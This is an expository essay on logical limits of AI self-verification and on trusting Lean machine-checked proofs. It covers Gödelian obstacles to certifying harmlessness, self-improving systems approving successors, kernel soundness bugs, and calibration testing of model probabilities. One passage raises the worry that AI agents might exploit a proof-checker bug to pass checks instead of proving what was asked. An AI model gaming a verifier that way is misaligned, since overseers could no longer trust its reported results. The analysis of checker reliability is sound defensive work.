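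Suppose the system A always finishes and gives the same output each time it is run on the same question. Let G be a program that runs A on the question of whether G halts. If A outputs "halts", G runs forever, and otherwise G stops at once. If A is accurate, it cannot output "halts", because G would then run forever. So G halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove this in a few lines, but A cannot output that answer.

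The human's advantage comes from the assumption that A is accurate. The short proof establishes only "if A is accurate, then G halts", and A could output that conditional without contradiction. A person faces the same problem with a program that waits for their own verdict and does the opposite. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing for strict human superiority. They note that a new version of A could solve G, but someone could then write a similar program for that version.

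Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to safety. If A always finishes and never enters a harmful state itself, there is a harmless program that A cannot certify as harmless. The program runs A on its own code and does harm only if A certifies it as harmless. Ordinary programs don't call the system that checks them, but Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that such calls may become plausible as AI systems become more general.

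A deadline helps less here than with Con(PA). For every T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program and give a short proof that, if A is accurate, the program does not halt within T steps. But A must itself run for almost T steps to confirm that the program does not halt in that time.

The definition of accuracy fits current AI systems poorly. It excludes any system with even a tiny chance of giving a wrong answer, and therefore every language model in use. It doesn't fit cautious users either. A user who is 99% sure that A is accurate can be at least 99% sure that G halts, but has no proof that it does, so this user no longer has a provably correct solution that A lacks.

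Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a weaker requirement that they call calibration. If A answers "halts" with probability p for a given program, that program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. They construct a program that halts with probability at least 0.99, but for which a calibrated A can never answer "halts". (They conclude that A must always answer "don't know", but their definition would also let it answer "does not halt" a fifth of the time.)

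Calibration normally concerns how often a system is right across many claims, and logical inductors achieve a version of it even for programs like G. For each n, let G_n be a program that computes the inductor's price on day n for "G_n halts", then halts if the price is below 80 cents and runs forever otherwise. "G_n halts" is then a liar sentence about its own price on day n, and that price tends to 80 cents as n grows. The inductor never has to abstain, but when n is large it can't be nearly certain on day n whether G_n halts.

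### Gödel, Tarski and Löb applied to language models

In *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, Majumdar (2026) treats the reasoning part of a generative model as a theory T that is consistent, has recognisable axioms and contains enough arithmetic. The system counts as solving a sentence if T proves or refutes it. Rosser's theorem gives a sentence that the system does not solve, Tarski's theorem prevents it from defining arithmetical truth, and Löb's theorem prevents it from proving that all its proofs are sound. Majumdar concludes that every model in an expanding series leaves some logical tasks unsolved.

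The conclusion holds for theories, but the argument does not establish it for models. Majumdar first defines a solved task as one for which the system produces a valid solution, and by that definition a system could solve a sentence that T leaves open. If T is PA, for example, a model can correctly answer that PA is consistent and give good reasons, although PA does not prove its own consistency.

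It is also doubtful that a language model has such a theory. It can contradict itself when asked the same question twice, so the set of its assertions may be inconsistent, and Gödel's theorems don't apply to an inconsistent set. If we accept only answers that come with a proof in some fixed theory, the theorems limit what those proofs can establish, but not what the model can guess correctly.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) instead use Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain and use its own source code. They use it to construct programs that simulate and modify themselves, and prove that no general method can decide whether a modification is an improvement. They find no evidence that current language models have the complete self-access that this construction requires. When a model without that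 access predicts its own behaviour, it is also partly uncertain about which program it is. This uncertainty is empirical, so deduction from the axioms of arithmetic would not remove it.

Zhang and colleagues also describe how self-improving systems decide which changes to keep. Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine rewrites its code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Practical systems use statistical estimates or tests instead; the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, relies on external benchmarks. The Löbian obstacle doesn't stop such a system from approving a successor, because it never requires a proof that the successor's reasoning is sound. But a benchmark consists of finitely many runs. Good results can support a prediction about similar runs of similar length, but they can't establish that the successor will never take a particular action.

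## Machine-checked proofs and the step from proof to truth

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He published it only as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a prose draft ran past 250,000 pages and that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole argument.

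People believe the theorem because Lean accepts the proof. If the software works, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms. Whether it is also true depends on how reliable those axioms are, and some theorems need more reliable axioms than others.

### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains a statement and its proof, both in a formal language. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step of the proof against fixed rules. Until recently, people had to write such proofs themselves. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026 an Anthropic project took 11 days to produce a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is 13 million lines long.

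Lean's rules belong to a type theory, which looks very different from set theory. But *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean proves exactly the same sentences about numbers and sets of numbers as ZFC∞, which is ZFC plus the axiom that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. These cardinals are infinite sizes so large that ZFC, if it is consistent, cannot prove that any exist.

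Logicians already knew that the two theories are equiconsistent, meaning that if either is consistent, so is the other. But equiconsistent theories can have different theorems. ZFC is equiconsistent with ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", yet a proof in the second theory is a poor reason to believe the theorem.

To carry results from ZFC∞ to Lean, Bresolin and Mamino use models of set theory with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which one can build inside Lean. A proof in ZFC∞ uses only finitely many axioms, so its conclusion holds in one of these models. The model's numbers and sets of numbers correspond one to one to Lean's, so Lean can prove the conclusion about its own numbers. This correspondence matters because one can also build, inside Lean, a model of ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent", whose numbers do not correspond to Lean's. To carry results from Lean to ZFC∞,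 they use Mario Carneiro's model of Lean's type theory inside set theory.

### How much trust each kind of theorem needs

Any theory that contains Robinson arithmetic proves every true Σ1 sentence. Both Lean's theory and ZFC∞ contain Robinson arithmetic after translation.

**Theorem.**

- If T is consistent, every Π1 sentence that T proves is true.
- If T is Σ1-sound, every Π2 sentence that T proves is true.

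*Proof.* Suppose T proves a false Π1 sentence. Its negation is a true Σ1 sentence, so T proves the negation too, and T is inconsistent.

Now suppose T is Σ1-sound and proves "for all m there is an n with R(m,n)". For each particular number m, T also proves "there is an n with R(m,n)". That is a Σ1 theorem of a Σ1-sound theory, so it is true. Since this holds for every m, the Π2 sentence is true. ∎

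A theory can be consistent and still prove false Σ1 or Π2 sentences. For example, PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but that axiom is a false Σ1 sentence.

A Σ1-sound theory can still prove false Σ2 sentences. Let T be PA plus "some Goodstein sequence never reaches 0", which is a false Σ2 sentence. If T proved a false Σ1 sentence s, then PA plus "not s" would prove Goodstein's theorem. But "not s" would be a true Π1 sentence, and PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem even with all true Π1 sentences as extra axioms. So T is Σ1-sound.

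| Form of the theorem | What makes it true | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Π1 | T is consistent | An inconsistent theory proves everything |
| Σ1 or Π2 | All Σ1 theorems of T are true | PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is consistent |
| Σ2 or Π3 | All Σ2 theorems of T are true | PA plus "some Goodstein sequence never reaches 0" is Σ1-sound |

The pattern continues upwards, because each case of a Π3 sentence is a Σ2 sentence, each case of a Π4 sentence is a Σ3 sentence, and so on.

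Bresolin and Mamino imagine a mathematician who receives a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. The conjecture is Π2, since it states that for every a there are twin primes above a. So the mathematician cannot conclude that it is true just from Lean's consistency. But someone who accepts the axioms of ZFC∞ as true can conclude that it is true, because by Bresolin and Mamino's theorem those axioms also prove the conjecture.

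### The Riemann hypothesis needs only consistency

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of a function of complex numbers, so it does not look like a Π1 sentence. In 2002, however, Jeffrey Lagarias proved it equivalent to the claim that, for every n ≥ 1,

σ(n) ≤ H_n + e^(H_n) · ln(H_n).

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and H_n is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.32.

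A program can compute the right side to any accuracy. If some n violated the inequality, a sufficiently accurate calculation would show it. The claim is therefore equivalent to "for all n and k, calculating the right side to k decimal places does not show that n violates the inequality", which is a Π1 statement.

Guy Robin had found a similar statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis in 1984. Robin's inequality is σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln(ln n) for every n above 5040, where γ is about 0.577. Maier reports that volunteers derived this inequality in Lean by combining Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization, and that the derivation passed a full check. So if Lean's theory is consistent, no n above 5040 violates the inequality, and by Robin's theorem the Riemann hypothesis is true. Accepting this conclusion requires believing only that assuming inaccessible cardinals leads to no contradiction,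 not that they exist.

A proof in Lean does not settle whether PA proves Lagarias's inequality. If PA does not prove it, the probability that a logical inductor over PA assigns to it will not converge to 1.

### The two halves of the matrix exponent

OpenAI claimed in November 2026 to have proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is 9/4, which would refute the long-standing conjecture that it is 2. Multiplying two large n × n matrices takes about n^ω arithmetic operations. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the 111-page preprint comes with a partial machine-checked proof.

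The result splits into a lower bound, ω ≥ 9/4, and an upper bound, ω ≤ 9/4. To find their quantifier levels we can use tensor rank. Consider methods that multiply n × n matrices A and B as follows:

1. Form r products, each of a weighted sum of entries of A and a weighted sum of entries of B.
2. Compute every entry of the answer as a weighted sum of these r products.

The weights are fixed complex numbers. The rank R(n) is the smallest r for which such a method exists. The usual way of multiplying 2 × 2 matrices uses eight products, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven.

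Small methods also give large ones. We can divide a 4 × 4 matrix into four 2 × 2 blocks, apply Strassen's method to the blocks, and apply it again inside each product, for a total of 7 · 7 = 49 products. In the same way, R(n^k) is at most R(n)^k for every n and k. A standard theorem says that ω is the smallest exponent at which R(n) can grow, ignoring arbitrarily small increases. So a method with r products for n × n matrices shows that n^ω is at most r. This gives two equivalences:

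- ω ≥ 9/4 exactly when R(n) ≥ n^(9/4) for every n ≥ 2.
- ω ≤ 9/4 exactly when for every k ≥ 1 there is an n ≥ 2 with R(n) < n^(9/4 + 1/k).

For the first equivalence, R(n) is always at least n^ω, so if ω is at least 9/4, R(n) is always at least n^(9/4). Conversely, if R(n) is always at least n^(9/4), then ω is at least 9/4. For the second, if ω is at most 9/4, then for every k, R(n) eventually falls below n^(9/4 + 1/k). Conversely, a single n with R(n) below n^(9/4 + 1/k) shows that ω is below 9/4 + 1/k, and if such an n exists for every k, then ω is at most 9/4.

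For given n and r, a method with r products exists exactly when a certain finite system of polynomial equations has a complex solution. Algebraic algorithms can decide this, although often very slowly. The lower bound is therefore a Π1 statement, and the upper bound is a Π2 statement.

The lower bound implies, for example, that multiplying 10 × 10 matrices takes at least 178 products, because 10^(9/4) is about 177.8. If the lower bound were false, someone could in principle write down a method that used fewer products than the bound allows, and a program could check it. So the lower bound is true if the theory that proves it is consistent. Inferring the truth of the upper bound from its proof requires Σ1-soundness. A theory that was consistent but not Σ1-sound could prove that a good enough n exists for k = 1,000 even if only a nonstandard n works.

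An explicit algorithm can reduce how much we must assume about a theory to trust its proof of the upper bound. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives one. Suppose such an algorithm comes with a formula f that gives a large enough n for each k. Then "for every k, R(f(k)) is below f(k)^(9/4 + 1/k)" is a Π1 sentence that implies the upper bound. If the theory proves this sentence, we need to assume only that the theory is consistent to conclude that the upper bound is true.

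### A question about sets of numbers

The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. This is not a sentence of arithmetic. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a counterexample that one of its models had found.

A set of numbers can code such an operator as an infinite matrix, and another set can code a closed subspace. The negative answer therefore has the form "there is a set X such that for every set Y, ...", where the rest quantifies only over numbers. This is a sentence of second-order arithmetic, so Bresolin and Mamino's theorem still applies, and Lean can prove it exactly when ZFC∞ can. But a theory whose theorems in ordinary arithmetic are all true can still prove false sentences of this form. Accepting the negative answer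 as true because the theory proves it therefore also requires trusting what the theory implies about sets of numbers.

### Wrong statements

All of this assumes that the formal statement means what people think it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3.

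The mistake in that example would make a proof impossible. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous, because the proof would succeed. The risk grows with the number of definitions behind a statement. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the exceptional groups.

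The Lean code released with a paper sometimes proves a different theorem from the paper's main one, so having Lean code does not mean that the main theorem has been checked. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper.

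The Riemann hypothesis is in a much better position. Its formal statement says that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, ..., then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities also put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

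A correct formal proof can also fail to support the written argument it supposedly translates. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof of blow-up in solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. An AI system that has to make Lean accept a proof may replace a faulty step in the text with a different argument that works.

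This is a serious objection to using Lean to certify a paper. It matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because then only the statement needs to be translated faithfully.

### Faulty checkers

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that, from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers N by 3N + 1 eventually leads to 1. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the disproof. Because the conjecture is Π2, no finite computation could have shown that the claim that some starting number never reaches 1 was false.

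According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), when the kernel processed certain definitions of new types, it built an auxiliary type and lost any parameter that the definition did not use. It then never checked what a proof had put in that position, so it could accept an expression of the wrong type. Such an expression could lead to a proof of False, from which everything follows. Nanoda did check that position, but an unrelated bug made it accept the same expression. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within about an hour.

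Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was harsher in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), writing that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura's account, published two days later, partly answers him. A security-focused AI system had found several more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Independent checkers help, but the Collatz case shows that we can't multiply their failure rates to get the chance that they all fail, because someone looking for bugs can combine one from each.

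Some false reports come from outside the kernel. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a fault in how Lean cuts up strings of text. The fault made versions up to 4.33.1 display check marks beside a nonsensical short proof. The code for the Riemann hypothesis uses version 4.33.1, but this fault cannot explain why it passed. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that nanoda, a checker written in Rust, accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes. Another checker, con-leche, accepted all 1,468,418 of the proof's declarations in just over three minutes. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

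Con-leche comes with a proof of its own correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. It assumes that this set theory is consistent, since Lean cannot prove its own soundness. So the proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker but provides no new reason to trust the axioms. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, which is why there is also a version in Rust.

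Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that some people worried AI agents might exploit a bug instead of proving what they were asked to prove. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless explicitly asked to. A reasoner that treats every checked sentence as certain is still fragile. If a proof of False entered a logical inductor's deductive process, no plausible world would be left, and the criterion would put no limits on later prices.

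A more careful reasoner would allow for error. The chance that a checked theorem is false is at most the sum of three chances: that the theorem is misstated, that the checkers are wrong, and that the theory is not sound enough for a theorem of that form. Maier reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero". For the Riemann hypothesis, the third chance is only the chance that ZFC∞ is inconsistent.

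### Scoring a model's probabilities

Proof checkers also make it easier to test the probabilities that language models assign to unproved claims. A tester can record a model's probability for each of many conjectures, wait for proofs and refutations, and see how well calibrated the probabilities were. The conjectures must still be open when the model's training ends, or the training data may contain the answers.

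The tester also has to ask whether each conjecture is true, not whether someone will prove it by a certain date.

But this test scores only the claims that somebody settles, and these may not be typical. Suppose a model gives 80% to each of 100 Π1 conjectures, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. If searches find counterexamples to all 20 false ones, but people prove only 40 of the true ones, then 40 of the 60 settled conjectures (67%) are true, and the model looks overconfident even though its probabilities match the whole set. The bias can also go the other way, because most of the false conjectures may stay open if their counterexamples are very large, like the one to Pólya's conjecture. With 60 proofs and only 5 counterexamples, 92% of the settled conjectures are true, and the same model looks too cautious.

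Waiting longer reduces this bias for conjectures that the checker's theory can settle, but not for others. The calibration theorem for logical inductors is similarly limited to sentences that the deductive process eventually settles.

A tester who accepts proofs from a stronger theory can score a model on more sentences. Lean's theory, for example, proves Con(PA) and Goodstein's theorem, which PA cannot prove. But if ZFC∞ is consistent, Lean will never prove that it is. A tester could penalise a model that was confident of Con(ZFC∞) if someone found a contradiction, but could never credit that model on the basis of a Lean proof. If no contradiction exists, a model that gives Con(ZFC∞) a probability of 0.999 and one that gives it 0.1 will both go unscored on this sentence.
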